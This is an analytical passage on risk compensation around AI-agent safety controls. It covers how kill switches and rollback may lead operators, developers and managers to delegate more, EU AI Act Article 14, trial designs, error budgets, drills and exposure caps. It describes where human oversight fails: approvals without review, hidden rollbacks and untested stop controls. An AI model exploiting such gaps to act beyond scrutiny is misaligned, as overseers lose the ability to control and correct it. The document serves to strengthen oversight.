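Bjoernskau points out in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that a motive isn't enough if people have no way to act on it. An operator whose company fixes every permission centrally can't switch to auto-approve after discovering the rewind function. Locking the settings limits offsetting but doesn't rule it out, because the operator can still hand over harder tasks or read the results less carefully, and neither change shows up in the permission settings. A firm can check how many settings operators can change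 themselves, and whether review times fall among those who can't change any.

### Whether fear was limiting delegation

Another of Elvik's factors is that people adapt more to a safety measure if they were already guarding against the danger it reduces. When a narrow road is widened, for example, the drivers who speed up are those who had slowed down because it was narrow. The same reasoning underlies the earlier choice model, in which a control causes a large offset only when expected loss is a large part of what holds the operator back.

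The developer survey suggests that offsetting varies between people, since far more developers asked for reliable agents than for reversible mistakes. Fear of lasting damage may strongly limit delegation among those who want reversibility. Many of the others may hold back because a poor agent wastes their time, and rollback would not change that much.

The best predictor of offsetting is a list, written before the control is introduced, of the jobs a team has refused to give its agents and the reasons why. Offsetting is more likely when the reason is "it might delete something" than when it is "it takes longer to explain than to do".

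Fear can also fade without any new control. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Vrolix reports that road deaths fell sharply at once and returned to their earlier level within about a year, as drivers got used to the change. This shows at most that drivers take extra care in an unfamiliar situation, although supporters of risk homeostasis cite it as evidence for a fixed target level of risk. Firms often install rollback just after an accident, when everybody is careful. If delegation rises again over the next year, the fading memory of the accident may explain the rise just as well as the rollback does.

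### Who bears the loss

An operator who bears none of the harm an agent causes has little reason to delegate more when a stop control is added, because the control only reduces harm to others. Such an operator may already have been delegating too much before the control existed.

Suppose an agent could do 100 tasks, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10 euros. Each task costs the operator 1 euro in fees and checking and carries 4 euros of expected harm. A stop control halves that harm. The operator delegates every task worth more than its cost to the operator. A delegated task is over-delegated if it is worth less than its total cost, including the expected harm to anyone. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the control, then with it.

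| Who bears the harm | Tasks delegated | Total harm in euros | Offset share | Over-delegated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 50, then 70 | 200, then 140 | 40% | 0, then 0 |
| Outsiders | 90, then 90 | 360, then 180 | 0% | 40, then 20 |
| Half each, and the control spares only the operator | 70, then 90 | 280, then 180 | 29% | 20, then 20 |

The operator who bears all the harm has the largest offset and never over-delegates. The operator who bears none has no offset, but 40 of the 90 tasks should not go to the agent without the control, and 20 still should not with it. A study that looked only for a change in behaviour would miss this over-delegation. The control is valuable here because the operator doesn't respond to it by delegating more.

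The mixed case is the most troubling for people outside the firm. Total harm falls, but the harm to outsiders rises from 140 to 180 euros because the control has removed the only loss that was restraining the operator. This is roughly the position of a company that can restore its own database after an agent's mistake but can't recall the customer details the agent has sent out.

These figures apply to operators who judge the harm correctly and care only about their own losses. Many operators also care about their customers, and contracts or lawsuits can shift part of the loss back to the operator. One can find out who bears the loss by checking which budget pays for an incident and whether customers can claim compensation.

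Sellers can shift risk too. In their NASA paper on the moral hazard of autonomy, Morris and colleagues describe a party that introduces an autonomous system without taking full responsibility for its failures. In their hypothetical example, a shop guarantees that a drone is safe and hides that it often loses navigation. A student who trusts the guarantee buys the drone to film a parade, and it falls and injures a flute player who had no part in the sale. Morris and colleagues do not count it as moral hazard when a seller openly lists the defects and refuses responsibility.

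By that standard, telling customers they can "always" roll back is more worrying than publishing a list of what rollback does not restore. But the distinction does little to protect outsiders. The flute player would have been hurt just as badly if the shop had disclosed the fault and the student had flown the drone anyway.

### Belief in the control and the visibility of failures

An operator who overrates a control can end up with more harm than before, as the earlier calculations showed. Vrolix describes a similar idea from the psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg, who compared how safe a road is with how safe it feels. For example, improving visibility at a junction makes it safer, but accidents can rise if drivers' sense of safety grows even more.

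The interviews at IBM offer some direct evidence on trust in protections. Fourteen of the 35 developers judged how ready they were to handle a risk partly by their confidence in the model, tools and other components. They tended to give a risk lower priority when they trusted those components. One worried less about agents calling tools wrongly because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". Giving a risk less attention is sensible if the trust is justified. The interviews don't establish whether it was, and the developers lacked reliable ways to tell whether their safeguards worked.

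A firm can check whether staff know how well its shutdown controls work by asking them how long a full stop would take and what a restore would recover, then comparing their answers with the results of the last trial. Staff can only guess at these answers if nobody has run a trial.

Rollback can create false confidence by hiding the agent's failures. Bhatia and Neuman describe a system that releases a held budget and retries a failed application in the background. The user sees a completed application and may conclude that the agent is reliable. A developer who has to press Esc twice and choose a restore point knows that something went wrong. Automatic recovery is therefore more likely than manual rewinding to make people trust an agent too much, even if both repair the same share of the damage.

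Bhatia and Neuman compare rollbacks with near misses in aviation, which safety programmes record even when nobody is hurt. They argue that every rollback should stay permanently on the record of the agent that caused it. A monthly report that counts completed tasks but not rollbacks is a simple warning sign. Nobody has measured whether hidden rollbacks lead operators to delegate more, but even careful operators could do so if they are learning from an incomplete record.

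### Developers who can rely on recovery

Bhatia and Neuman argue that no check can verify what a user wanted, so an agent can only estimate how well an action matches the request. The developer therefore has to decide how certain the agent must be before it acts without asking. If this threshold is high, the agent interrupts people so often that they start approving without reading. Lowering it means the agent acts on more wrong guesses.

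Bhatia and Neuman hypothesize that easy recovery creates a moral hazard. It tempts developers to lower the threshold for acting without asking the user, because a wrong guess that the system can quietly undo seems to matter less than another prompt, while others pay for the computing and the constant repairs. They have not measured the effect, and they acknowledge that risk compensation is still disputed even in road safety.

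Letting an agent act without asking at a lower level of confidence could be reasonable in one product and harmful in another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a prompt takes 10 cents' worth of the user's time and always prevents a wrong action, which would cost 10 euros. The agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1%. If rollback repairs 90% of the loss, a wrong action costs only 1 euro, and the agent should ask only when the chance exceeds 10%.

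Suppose an agent faces 100 actions whose chances of being wrong are spread evenly between 0 and 10%. Before rollback is available, it takes ten of them without asking, with an expected harm of 0.50 euros, and prompts the user about the other 90, which costs 9 euros. With rollback, it takes all 100 without asking, and the expected harm is 5 euros. This tenfold increase far more than offsets the safety gain from rollback, but the total cost including prompts falls from 9.50 to 5 euros, so a user who bears all of it is better off.

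The result reverses if the developer applies the new threshold to actions that rollback can't undo. The same 100 actions would then save 9 euros' worth of prompts but cause 50 euros of expected harm. Bhatia and Neuman would therefore make reversibility the main factor in deciding how certain an agent must be before it acts.

Developers may not notice when they have set the threshold too low. Bhatia and Neuman point out that the feedback used to tune it measures what users tolerate, not whether the agent understood them. If users can easily recover from wrong guesses, they will probably complain less, and the developer may take the drop in complaints as a sign that the agent has improved.

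The IBM interviews are consistent with part of the hypothesis. Developers focused more on risks they didn't know how to control and gave lower priority to those whose fix looked straightforward. Mistakes that the system can undo seem to belong in the lower-priority group. Fifteen of the 35 also described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their role. One said that an agent's failure to reproduce its results was the organisation's responsibility, because "I'm the tech guy". Someone who thinks this way could easily leave mistakes to a recovery system that another team maintains.

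Some evidence goes against this hypothesis. Thirteen developers prioritized risks that could put users off, and an agent that keeps guessing wrong may lose customers even if it undoes its mistakes. The interviews also did not compare teams with and without rollback. One could test the hypothesis on a particular product by checking whether the share of actions the agent takes without asking rises in the release that introduces rollback, and whether it rises for emails and payments as well as for files.

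### Managers and customers who approve deployments

An operator adjusts delegation task by task, but a manager often makes a single decision to allow or refuse an agent. If a manager approves an agent only because it has a kill switch, the firm is exposed to everything the agent does instead of nothing, even if operators don't change their behavior. A firm whose operators bear none of the harm could still delegate more when a stop control is added, because the people who approve its deployments might bear some of that harm.

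Managers usually know less about the control than operators do. They read about it in a proposal and seldom watch anyone use it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert saying that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and think they no longer have to worry once a human is looking over the system. This is an observation from practice, not a measurement, but it fits the forecasting experiments, in which even a token power to adjust a model made people more willing to use it.

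A kill switch may also protect the person who approves the agent. If something goes wrong, a manager who can point to a control looks less negligent than one who can't, even if the control was useless. A customer's purchasing department has a similar reason to ask only whether a product has a kill switch. Both would then get most of the personal benefit from the switch existing and little extra from it working well. Researchers could use approval records to examine this hypothesis. A record that states how quickly the switch halted the agent in a trial and what damage remained, rather than just showing a ticked box, suggests that someone judged the control. Researchers could also ask whether the manager would have approved the agent without the switch.

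### When a weak safety rule backfires

A safety requirement for one company can also change what another company does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with two companies. The first develops a general-purpose AI model and chooses how much to invest in its performance and safety. The second adapts the model for a particular use, such as healthcare, and can improve both further. The companies share the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

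The math is easiest to follow if we consider only safety. Suppose each company's costs rise with the square of its own effort, and revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety. With no rules, the developer brings safety to 4 on some scale and the specialist adds 6, for a total of 10. Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 9. The rule looks harmless because the product already exceeds that level.

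In this example, requiring a safety level of 9 lowers the product's safety from 10 to 9. The specialist must reach 9 to sell anything, so the developer can stop spending on safety. It loses the revenue from one unit of safety but saves the cost of four. Without the rule, the specialist would have added only 6 after such a cut, and the developer would have lost more in revenue than it saved. A rule requiring only 7 would change nothing, because the developer would again lose too much revenue by cutting back.

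Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule backfires in this way whenever costs are quadratic and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A rule backfires only if the level it requires is no higher than the market would have reached anyway, and never if it covers only the developer. Suitably strong rules for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can invest knowing that the other won't take advantage of it. But if a rule is too strict, the specialist may give up on the product.

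A law that required firms using agents to have a kill switch, and little else, could be a weak rule of this kind. The developer of the underlying model might rely on its customers' legally required kill switches and put less effort into preventing bad behaviour. This would not be risk compensation in the usual sense, because the developer need not feel any safer.

Applying the model to kill switches goes beyond what Laufer and colleagues proved. They treat safety as a single quantity that both companies add to, but a stop control can't always replace prevention, especially when actions are irreversible. Real developers also have reputations to protect and customers who can switch to a competitor. The model has not been tested on data, but a regulator could look for the effect by checking whether developers cut their own safety testing after a rule for their customers comes into force.

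### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to reach the organisation using them in a form that lets the people assigned to do so oversee them "as appropriate and proportionate", according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and ignore, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state", in the wording given by activemind.legal.

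Requiring a safe state demands more than an off switch. If an agent stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, someone may pay the supplier again. It is unclear how strictly regulators will interpret "safe state", partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerned quality management.

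Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It doesn't cover over-reliance on the stop button. An overseer could read every output sceptically and still agree to a dangerous use because the system can be interrupted. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 journal article, argues that the law's focus on AI providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The awareness requirement is also hard to enforce, because inspectors can test a stop button much more easily than an overseer's awareness.

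Article 14 of the EU AI Act is not yet binding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

Many agents will remain outside it even then. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding on credit and controlling safety in critical infrastructure. An agent that rejects loan applications would probably qualify, but one that rewrites a web shop's login page or pays the shop's suppliers normally would not.

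Whether Article 14 could backfire as in Laufer and colleagues' theoretical model depends on the rest of the AI Act. A company that provides a high-risk system will often have built it on another developer's AI model, which makes the company the "specialist" in their terms. But the Act also has rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, so the developer isn't free to cut its safety work to nothing. The theoretical model can't show whether those rules are strong enough to prevent the effect.

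### Two deployments compared

Suppose a company uses one agent to write code in a test project, where version control keeps every earlier state and nothing touches live data. It uses another to pay suppliers and email customers, with a switch that halts it immediately. The entries below compare the conditions for the two agents, based on what one would expect in a typical company.

| Condition | Coding agent in the test project | Agent that sends payments and emails |
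|---|---|---|
| People know of the control | Yes, developers use it often | Yes, but perhaps nobody has pressed it |
| The control affects their work | Yes, failed attempts become cheap | Hardly, until an emergency |
| They gain by changing | Yes, through less reading and more attempts | Yes, through fewer approvals |
| They are free to change | Mostly, through their own settings | Payment limits restrict staff, though a manager can raise them |
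| Fear was limiting delegation | Only a little, since a mistake costs an hour or two | Probably more than anything else |
| Who bears the loss | The team | The company, its suppliers and its customers |
| Belief matches performance | Fairly well, because daily use corrects it | Doubtful without trials |
| Failures stay visible | To the developer, but not always to managers | Often only after a complaint or an audit |
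| Pressure for output | Often high | High when invoices pile up |

Developers in the test project meet all four of Hedlund's conditions, so they will probably delegate more, mostly because they will stop reading every step. There is little reason to prevent this. If version control removes 90% of the harm, exposure would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit, and even then the team would lose only some of its own time. One exception is when bad code gets through the test project and reaches customers, because the team's rollback then no longer protects everyone exposed.

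The staff who run the payments agent should hardly change what they delegate if they understand that the switch can't recall an email. The manager is more likely to offset the switch's benefit by delegating more. The manager had kept the agent away from payments out of fear, and a switch that halts it "at once" seems to address that fear. If the switch prevents only a fifth of the harm, a 25% rise in exposure would cancel its benefit, and a manager could exceed that by raising one payment limit.

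The first deployment may also make a company more confident in the second. Suppose the coding agent gets five of every 100 tasks wrong, and developers rewind and redo four of those five. A manager who sees only the finished work counts one failure per 100 tasks and lets the agent handle 2,000 payments a month, expecting about 20 mistakes. If the agent's error rate is the same for payments as for code, it will make about 100 mistakes a month, without developers to rewind them.

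## How to test for offsetting in a deployment and limit it

A company about to install a stop control or rollback decides which teams get it and when, so it can compare how much teams delegate with and without the control. Published records of agent use don't allow that comparison. The company needs records from before the control arrives, and many companies don't keep them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

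### What to record before the control arrives

The advice to establish a baseline first also appears in Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), which is about AI spending in general. For delegation, a baseline should cover a month or more and include at least:

- the auto-approve rate, counted separately for files, shell commands, emails and payments
- the risk of the tasks people hand over
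- the systems, credentials and spending limits the agent can use
- how long the agent runs, and how many actions it takes, before a person checks its work
- the share of its actions that rollback can't undo

Task risk is the hardest of these to measure. One workable method is to estimate the expected loss from each kind of action before any stop or rollback. A company might put a file edit in a test project at 1 cent, a change to live code at 50 cents and a payment at 2% of its amount. The sum of these estimates over all of a team's logged actions is that team's exposure. The estimates will be wrong, but that distorts the comparison only if the mix of work changes, so it is worth repeating the calculation with the estimates for the riskiest actions doubled. Whoever estimates losses for the doubtful cases should not know which teams have the control.

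The baseline also needs a list of the jobs each team has refused to give its agents and who can change each refusal, because the logs can't show growth in an area previously closed to agents.

### Varying the control and the knowledge of it

If teams choose for themselves whether to use a new control, cautious teams may adopt it first, which could hide its effect. The company should assign the control to teams at random instead. It can also vary whether the control exists separately from whether staff know about it.

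Suppose teams without the control average 100 euros of damage a month, teams with an unannounced control average 50, and teams that know they have the control average 70. The control itself prevents 50 euros of damage and the change in behaviour adds back 20, so the offset share is 20/50, or 40%.

This works for controls that don't depend on the user, such as an automatic halt, a nightly backup or a switch that the security team holds. A rewind function, by contrast, can prevent harm only if people know about it. For a control that users must know about, the company can use its logs to measure the growth in exposure, use practice runs to estimate the share of harm prevented, and put both into the earlier offset formula.

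The cleanest way to isolate the change in behaviour would be to tell some teams about a control that doesn't exist. No company should do this on live systems, because people might rely on the control. Researchers could do it in a copy of the system with invented customers and fake payments, provided they tell participants the truth afterwards. Participants who know nothing is at stake may take more risks than they would at work.

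A company that knows its agents can destroy live data shouldn't withhold a control such as backups from half its teams for the sake of a trial. It can instead give the control to every team in a random order. Twelve teams might receive it in four waves of three, a month apart, with those still waiting serving as the comparison. The comparison ends when the last wave gets the control, so the trial may miss slow changes in behaviour. Longer gaps between waves reduce this problem but make some teams wait longer.

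Customers and suppliers have not agreed to take part in the trial, so approval for payments and outside emails should stay in place in every group. The company should decide beforehand how much damage would end the trial. Staff should know that a trial is under way and that the logs record their settings, even if they learn the details only at the end. Managers should not use those logs to judge anyone's performance, because that would be unfair and would teach people to hide their rollbacks.

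### How many sessions a trial needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in auto-approve from 20% to 25% of sessions. The usual standards are 5% significance, which means that a control with no effect would produce a false alarm one time in twenty, and 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. The number of sessions needed in each group is

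n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With 0.20 and 0.25, n is about 1,100.

That figure is right only if sessions are independent, but sessions by the same user resemble each other. With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number of sessions has to be multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. Each group then needs about 7,300 sessions from about 370 users. The 0.3 is an assumption, although in Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers accounted for a similar share of the variation in autonomy. Running the trial for longer only slightly reduces the number of users needed. With 100 sessions per user, each group would still need about 340 users.

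Assigning whole teams requires even more sessions, because teammates copy each other's habits. If the correlation between sessions by different members of a ten-person team is only 0.05, each group needs about 17,000 sessions, or 86 teams. Adjusting for each team's earlier auto-approve rate could roughly halve this if the earlier rate predicts the later one well (a correlation of about 0.7). Without that adjustment, a company that splits 12 such teams into two equal groups could reliably detect only a jump from 20% to about 40%.

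Incidents are much rarer than changes of settings, so they need far larger samples.

| Difference to detect | Sessions per group, if independent |
|---|---|
| Auto-approve rises from 20% to 25% | 1,100 |
| Exposure per session rises by 25% | 2,300 |
| Incidents halve from 1 in 10,000 sessions | 471,000 |
| Incidents are 0.7 instead of 0.5 per 10,000 sessions | 2.4 million |

The exposure figure assumes that the standard deviation of exposure between sessions is three times the average. The last row matches the earlier example, in which staff who knew about the control offset 40% of its benefit. A company whose 1,000 developers each run 20 sessions a week would need 47 weeks to confirm that the control halves incidents, and more than four years to detect the offset. If the company assigned users individually, one week of sessions would in principle be enough to detect the rise in auto-approve.

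In a trial with 7,300 sessions per group, the expected number of incidents in each group would be less than one, so finding no difference in incidents would provide almost no evidence about safety. This is the main reason to compare exposure as well as incidents.

The auto-approve rate alone is not enough to test for offsetting either. If approvals had been preventing 30% of the harm, switching every session to auto-approve would increase exposure by only 32%, as long as the work stayed the same. A large offset would have to come from riskier tasks, wider access or more work, which are harder to measure from a settings file.

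### What can distort the result

A company may improve its rollback only after it has delegated more work to AI. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly merged code changes more than doubled with AI, and that the company then revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. Anyone who later compared companies with good and poor rollback might wrongly conclude that rollback had encouraged Spotify to delegate more.

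New models and large changes in volume can distort the results of a trial that lasts months. The interview *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Twelvefold growth would hide any plausible effect of a stop control in a before-and-after comparison. Comparing teams over the same weeks removes most of this distortion, because a new model reaches all of them at once. But the control may matter more with one model than with another, so the analysis should treat the periods before and after a release separately. The company should also keep the default settings fixed throughout the trial, because the groups would look alike if a supplier switched everyone to auto mode halfway through.

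Experience has a similar effect, because experienced users tend to auto-approve more often. A team that gained practice during the trial could therefore auto-approve more even without a new control. Random assignment accounts for this on average, but in a small trial the company should also balance the groups by experience.

Google expects most companies that have only just adopted AI to go through a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability, of unpredictable depth and length. A company that installs rollback during the dip may credit rollback with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

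A few teams may also account for most of the change. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) analyses more than 28 million automated build and release runs for CircleCI, which sells the software that runs them. Average throughput rose by 59%, and almost all of the gain went to the top teams. If agent use is similarly uneven, one very active team could determine the result of a trial. To reduce this risk, the company can group teams by their earlier activity and randomise within each group.

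Novelty can bias the result in either direction. In the first weeks, people may try the rewind function on wild requests to see what it does, or ignore it until they trust it. It makes sense to report the first month's results separately and continue the test for at least three more months.

Unreported rollbacks are probably the most serious measurement problem, because the control itself can create them. When an agent deletes a table, a team without rollback has to ask for help, which generates an incident report, while a team with rollback restores the table in two minutes and tells nobody. The company would then see fewer reported incidents even if agents deleted tables twice as often. It should count deletions and restores from system logs, including Git restores and automatic ones, and record the damage as it stood before the restore.

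### Error budgets

Software operations teams already use error budgets to let people use a safety margin up to a limit. An error budget is the amount of failure a team agrees to tolerate over a period. For example, a service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Until those minutes are used up, the team may release new features as fast as it likes. After that, it releases only fixes until the budget recovers. Google's operations engineers popularised the method, partly to settle arguments between developers who wanted to release features and operations staff who wanted to prevent failures.

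This is in effect a planned offset. If each bad release causes ten minutes of downtime, the budget allows four a month, and if better rollback cuts the downtime to two minutes, it allows 21. A team that uses its whole budget in both cases has used all of the safety gain to release faster, much as risk homeostasis predicts. But here the company chose the target openly and has a rule for what happens when the team reaches it, although one long outage can still exceed the budget.

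Applying error budgets to agents would require two changes. First, irreversible harm, such as a leaked customer list, needs its own budget because downtime doesn't measure it. For some actions, that budget should be close to zero. Second, teams would need to charge exposure to the budget instead of incidents, using the price list from the trial, because serious incidents are too rare to guide delegation. A team that expects one every two years would see an untouched budget in most months, however recklessly it delegated. Nobody appears to have tested error budgets as a way to govern what people delegate to AI agents.

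### What DORA found about speed and stability

The best-known evidence on whether faster releases reduce stability comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Its *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025) compared people with similar traits, environments and processes. Those who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput but also more instability, meaning more failed changes and unplanned fixes. These are survey comparisons, and Google cautions against reading them as causal.

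Google found no evidence that AI adoption weakened the link between instability and its usual harms. Instability still went with worse product performance and more burnout. This tested a version of the usual argument for relying on rollback, which is that instability matters less when a team can repair everything quickly. The result concerns AI adoption rather than rollback, but it is a good reason not to assume that quick repairs make frequent failures harmless.

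Google also calls the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth", because nearly 40% of respondents belonged to groups that did well on both. That proves a team can be fast and stable, but a manager can't infer from it what will happen when a particular team speeds up, since skill may explain both frequent releases and few failures. Google Cloud (2025) adds that a larger volume of changes leads to instability where teams lack strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. The trade-off may well be real for many teams, then, and avoidable for those that have these practices. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve first, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

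The 2026 DORA report on returns from AI treats instability as a cost. The report's sample calculator assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, which adds $344,000 in downtime costs (InfoQ, 2026). Readers are meant to replace this assumption with their own figures. The effect of such a rise is easy to underrate, because if the number of changes also doubles, the number of failures rises 2.4-fold.

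More recent data show a worse result, though they come from a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that among 22,000 developers in 2026, production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Pull requests also became 51.3% larger, which may explain part of the rise, but incidents per unit of code would still have more than doubled. At the software company that doubled its output, by contrast, reverts per change fell. Incidents and reverts are different measures, and the companies may differ too, so planning around either figure would be unwise.

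DORA's annual survey can't settle the question for agents. In Coelho's interview, the technology journalist Jennifer Riggins notes that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an AI agent. Most of the results therefore describe people who used AI as an assistant. Riggins also notes that Google has decided to stop running the survey.

### Permissions based on reversibility

No published trial shows that any remedy reduces offsetting with AI agents. The case for each one rests on reasoning, evidence from other fields or small tests of something related.

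Setting permissions by reversibility is probably the place to start, because it allows the extra delegation that rollback has made safe and blocks the rest. An agent could edit files under version control without asking and make returnable purchases up to a spending limit, but would need approval for anything it can't undo. Bhatia and Neuman favour this approach because reversibility determines whether a remedy exists.

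Sorting actions into reversible and irreversible is difficult because the same action can be either, depending on the circumstances. A deletion can be undone if the folder has a fresh backup, but is otherwise permanent. An edit that puts the wrong price on a web page is reversible until a customer relies on that price. A company therefore has to sort actions by where they take place as well as by type, keep the list current, and treat unknown actions as irreversible. This takes engineering time and will stop some harmless work.

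In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that decides for each action whether to proceed, proceed and mention it, or ask. The decision depends on the size of the change, how much code it could affect, security and the developer's past decisions. They compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks with 11 file changes in all, using simulated developers and another AI model as judge. For a cautious developer, the model judged that four check-ins were needed. Hedwig made all four and two unnecessary ones, while Claude Code, which had written instructions to check in, made only two. For a permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still made four.

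Eleven changes are far too few to establish how often either system asks when it should, and the test didn't measure harm. The result still supports enforcing important limits outside the model, as Hedwig does with its strictest rules, rather than writing them into the instructions.

Hedwig also learns to ask less often as approvals accumulate, which could be a mistake. In the test, a developer who approved at least 90% of actions was counted as preferring fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of prompts, probably often without much review. A system that learns from such approvals would give the agent permanent permission for actions that people had approved without paying attention. A company that uses adaptive permissions should exclude irreversible actions from the learning.

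### Keeping human approval for irreversible actions

Operators can keep requiring approval for irreversible actions without interrupting the agent often if those actions are as rare as Anthropic's sample suggests. At 0.8% of actions, an agent would stop about once every 125 actions, though a payments agent would stop far more often. Reviewers who see one prompt an hour may read it more carefully than those who see one a minute, but nobody has shown this for coding agents.

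Developers seem willing to accept some of these interruptions. Wu and colleagues found that 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But developers don't always review actions carefully before approving them, and high stakes evidently aren't enough to make them do so. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

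What the reviewer sees may matter more. Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve destructive commands. They may have been more careful people, but a request is also easier to judge when it shows its consequences. A payment prompt could display the recipient, the amount, whether the company has paid this account before, and a warning that the company can't recall the money. Bhatia and Neuman propose a similar summary for cases where stopping would itself cause a loss. It would list what the agent has completed, what the system has undone, what is pending and what nobody can reverse. The user would then choose which loss to accept.

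Somebody has to make that choice, but the user may be asleep when an overnight agent reaches a payment. Bhatia and Neuman say they don't know how such decisions should reach the right person when work has passed through many agents. The simplest rule is for the agent to wait, which delays the work until morning. If waiting would be harmful, the company should name a deputy before it starts the agent.

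### Logging rollbacks as near misses

Bhatia and Neuman propose keeping every rollback on record. Each rollback would lower the standing of the agent that caused it and of whoever issued the agent's permission, even if the agent was trying to cooperate. Older security systems also lowered trust after suspicious events, but they were meant to catch hostile strangers.

To limit over-delegation, people should also see the record. A penalty on the agent may not deter developers from lowering its threshold for acting without asking. A monthly count of rollbacks next to the count of finished tasks would show managers errors they would miss by looking only at the finished work. In the earlier example, the manager who planned 2,000 payments a month would have seen five errors per 100 tasks instead of one.

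Logging every rollback the same way would make near misses hard to find among routine rollbacks, such as those of a developer who tries three designs and discards two. Each log entry should therefore record what would have happened without the rollback. The developer can pick one answer from a list: nothing, lost work, harm to a live system, or harm to someone outside the organization.

Near-miss logging could also discourage rollback. If each use counts against a team, people will repair damage by hand or leave it, just as Cirrus pilots delayed pulling the parachute. Aviation's reporting schemes usually protect people who report their own mistakes, and a company that copies their forms would be wise to copy that protection too. Near-miss logging has not been tested with AI agents, either to reduce incidents or to restrain delegation.

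### Stop drills with published results

In a stop drill, someone starts a harmless but unwanted task, and the company measures how long staff take to notice it, halt it and restore what it changed. The drill provides the numbers for the break-even calculation and corrects false beliefs about the control. Afterwards, the company should tell everyone who delegates work how long the stop took, which systems it did not reach and what the restore did not recover.

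Recovery probably takes longer than many teams expect. In the 2025 DORA survey, 21% of respondents said they usually restored service within an hour of a bad change. About 44% needed a day or more, and about 15% needed more than a week. Those figures cover ordinary software failures, and cleaning up after errors by an agent with several subagents may take longer.

A few successful shutdown drills are weak evidence, since even after ten in a row the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Announced drills also make shutdown look more reliable than it is, because the right person is already at the right screen. Useful drills are unannounced and held at inconvenient times. They run on a copy of the live system where a real halt would hurt customers, with some runs on the live system when the company can tolerate the disruption. Drills take staff time and interrupt work.

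Drills could also increase delegation. A manager who sees a drill stop agents in 40 seconds may let them work in a new area. That is fine if 40 seconds is fast enough for that area, so the published result should include how much harm an agent could do in that time. The best evidence for drills comes from the Cirrus training programme, after which pilots used the parachute more and fatal accidents became rarer. No comparable study has tested stop drills for AI agents.

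### Caps on exposure

Unlike the other remedies, a cap limits the damage no matter how people respond. A company can cap an agent's payments per day, its outside emails per hour, the number of records it may change before a check, or the number of agents one person may run at once.

To keep total harm below its original level, the cap on exposure must be below the break-even point. If the control prevents half of the harm, that point is twice the old exposure, and a cap at 1.5 times the old exposure would keep expected harm at or below 75% of its original level. If the control turned out to prevent only a fifth of the harm, the same cap would allow expected harm to rise to 120%. The company should therefore set the cap using a pessimistic estimate of how much harm the control prevents, and raise it only after drills support a higher estimate. Irreversible actions need their own cap. Otherwise,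 a team could use the extra exposure allowed for file edits, which can be rolled back, to send more emails, which can't.

Working in small batches is a mild form of the same idea, because a change to ten files can do less damage before the next check than a change to a thousand. Google lists small batches and strong version control among seven practices that were associated with larger benefits from AI. This gives some support to pairing rollback with limits, but it comes from the same survey, in which most respondents had not used agents.

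A cap blocks good work as well as bad. If a payments agent reaches its limit at noon, invoices go unpaid and somebody will ask for a higher limit. Staff may also split a large payment into small ones or move work to an account that is still under its limit. The company should apply the cap to the total across accounts, enforce it in the payment system where the agent can't change it, and require someone who doesn't benefit from an increase to approve it. How well such caps work for AI agents and how quickly managers raise them are also untested.
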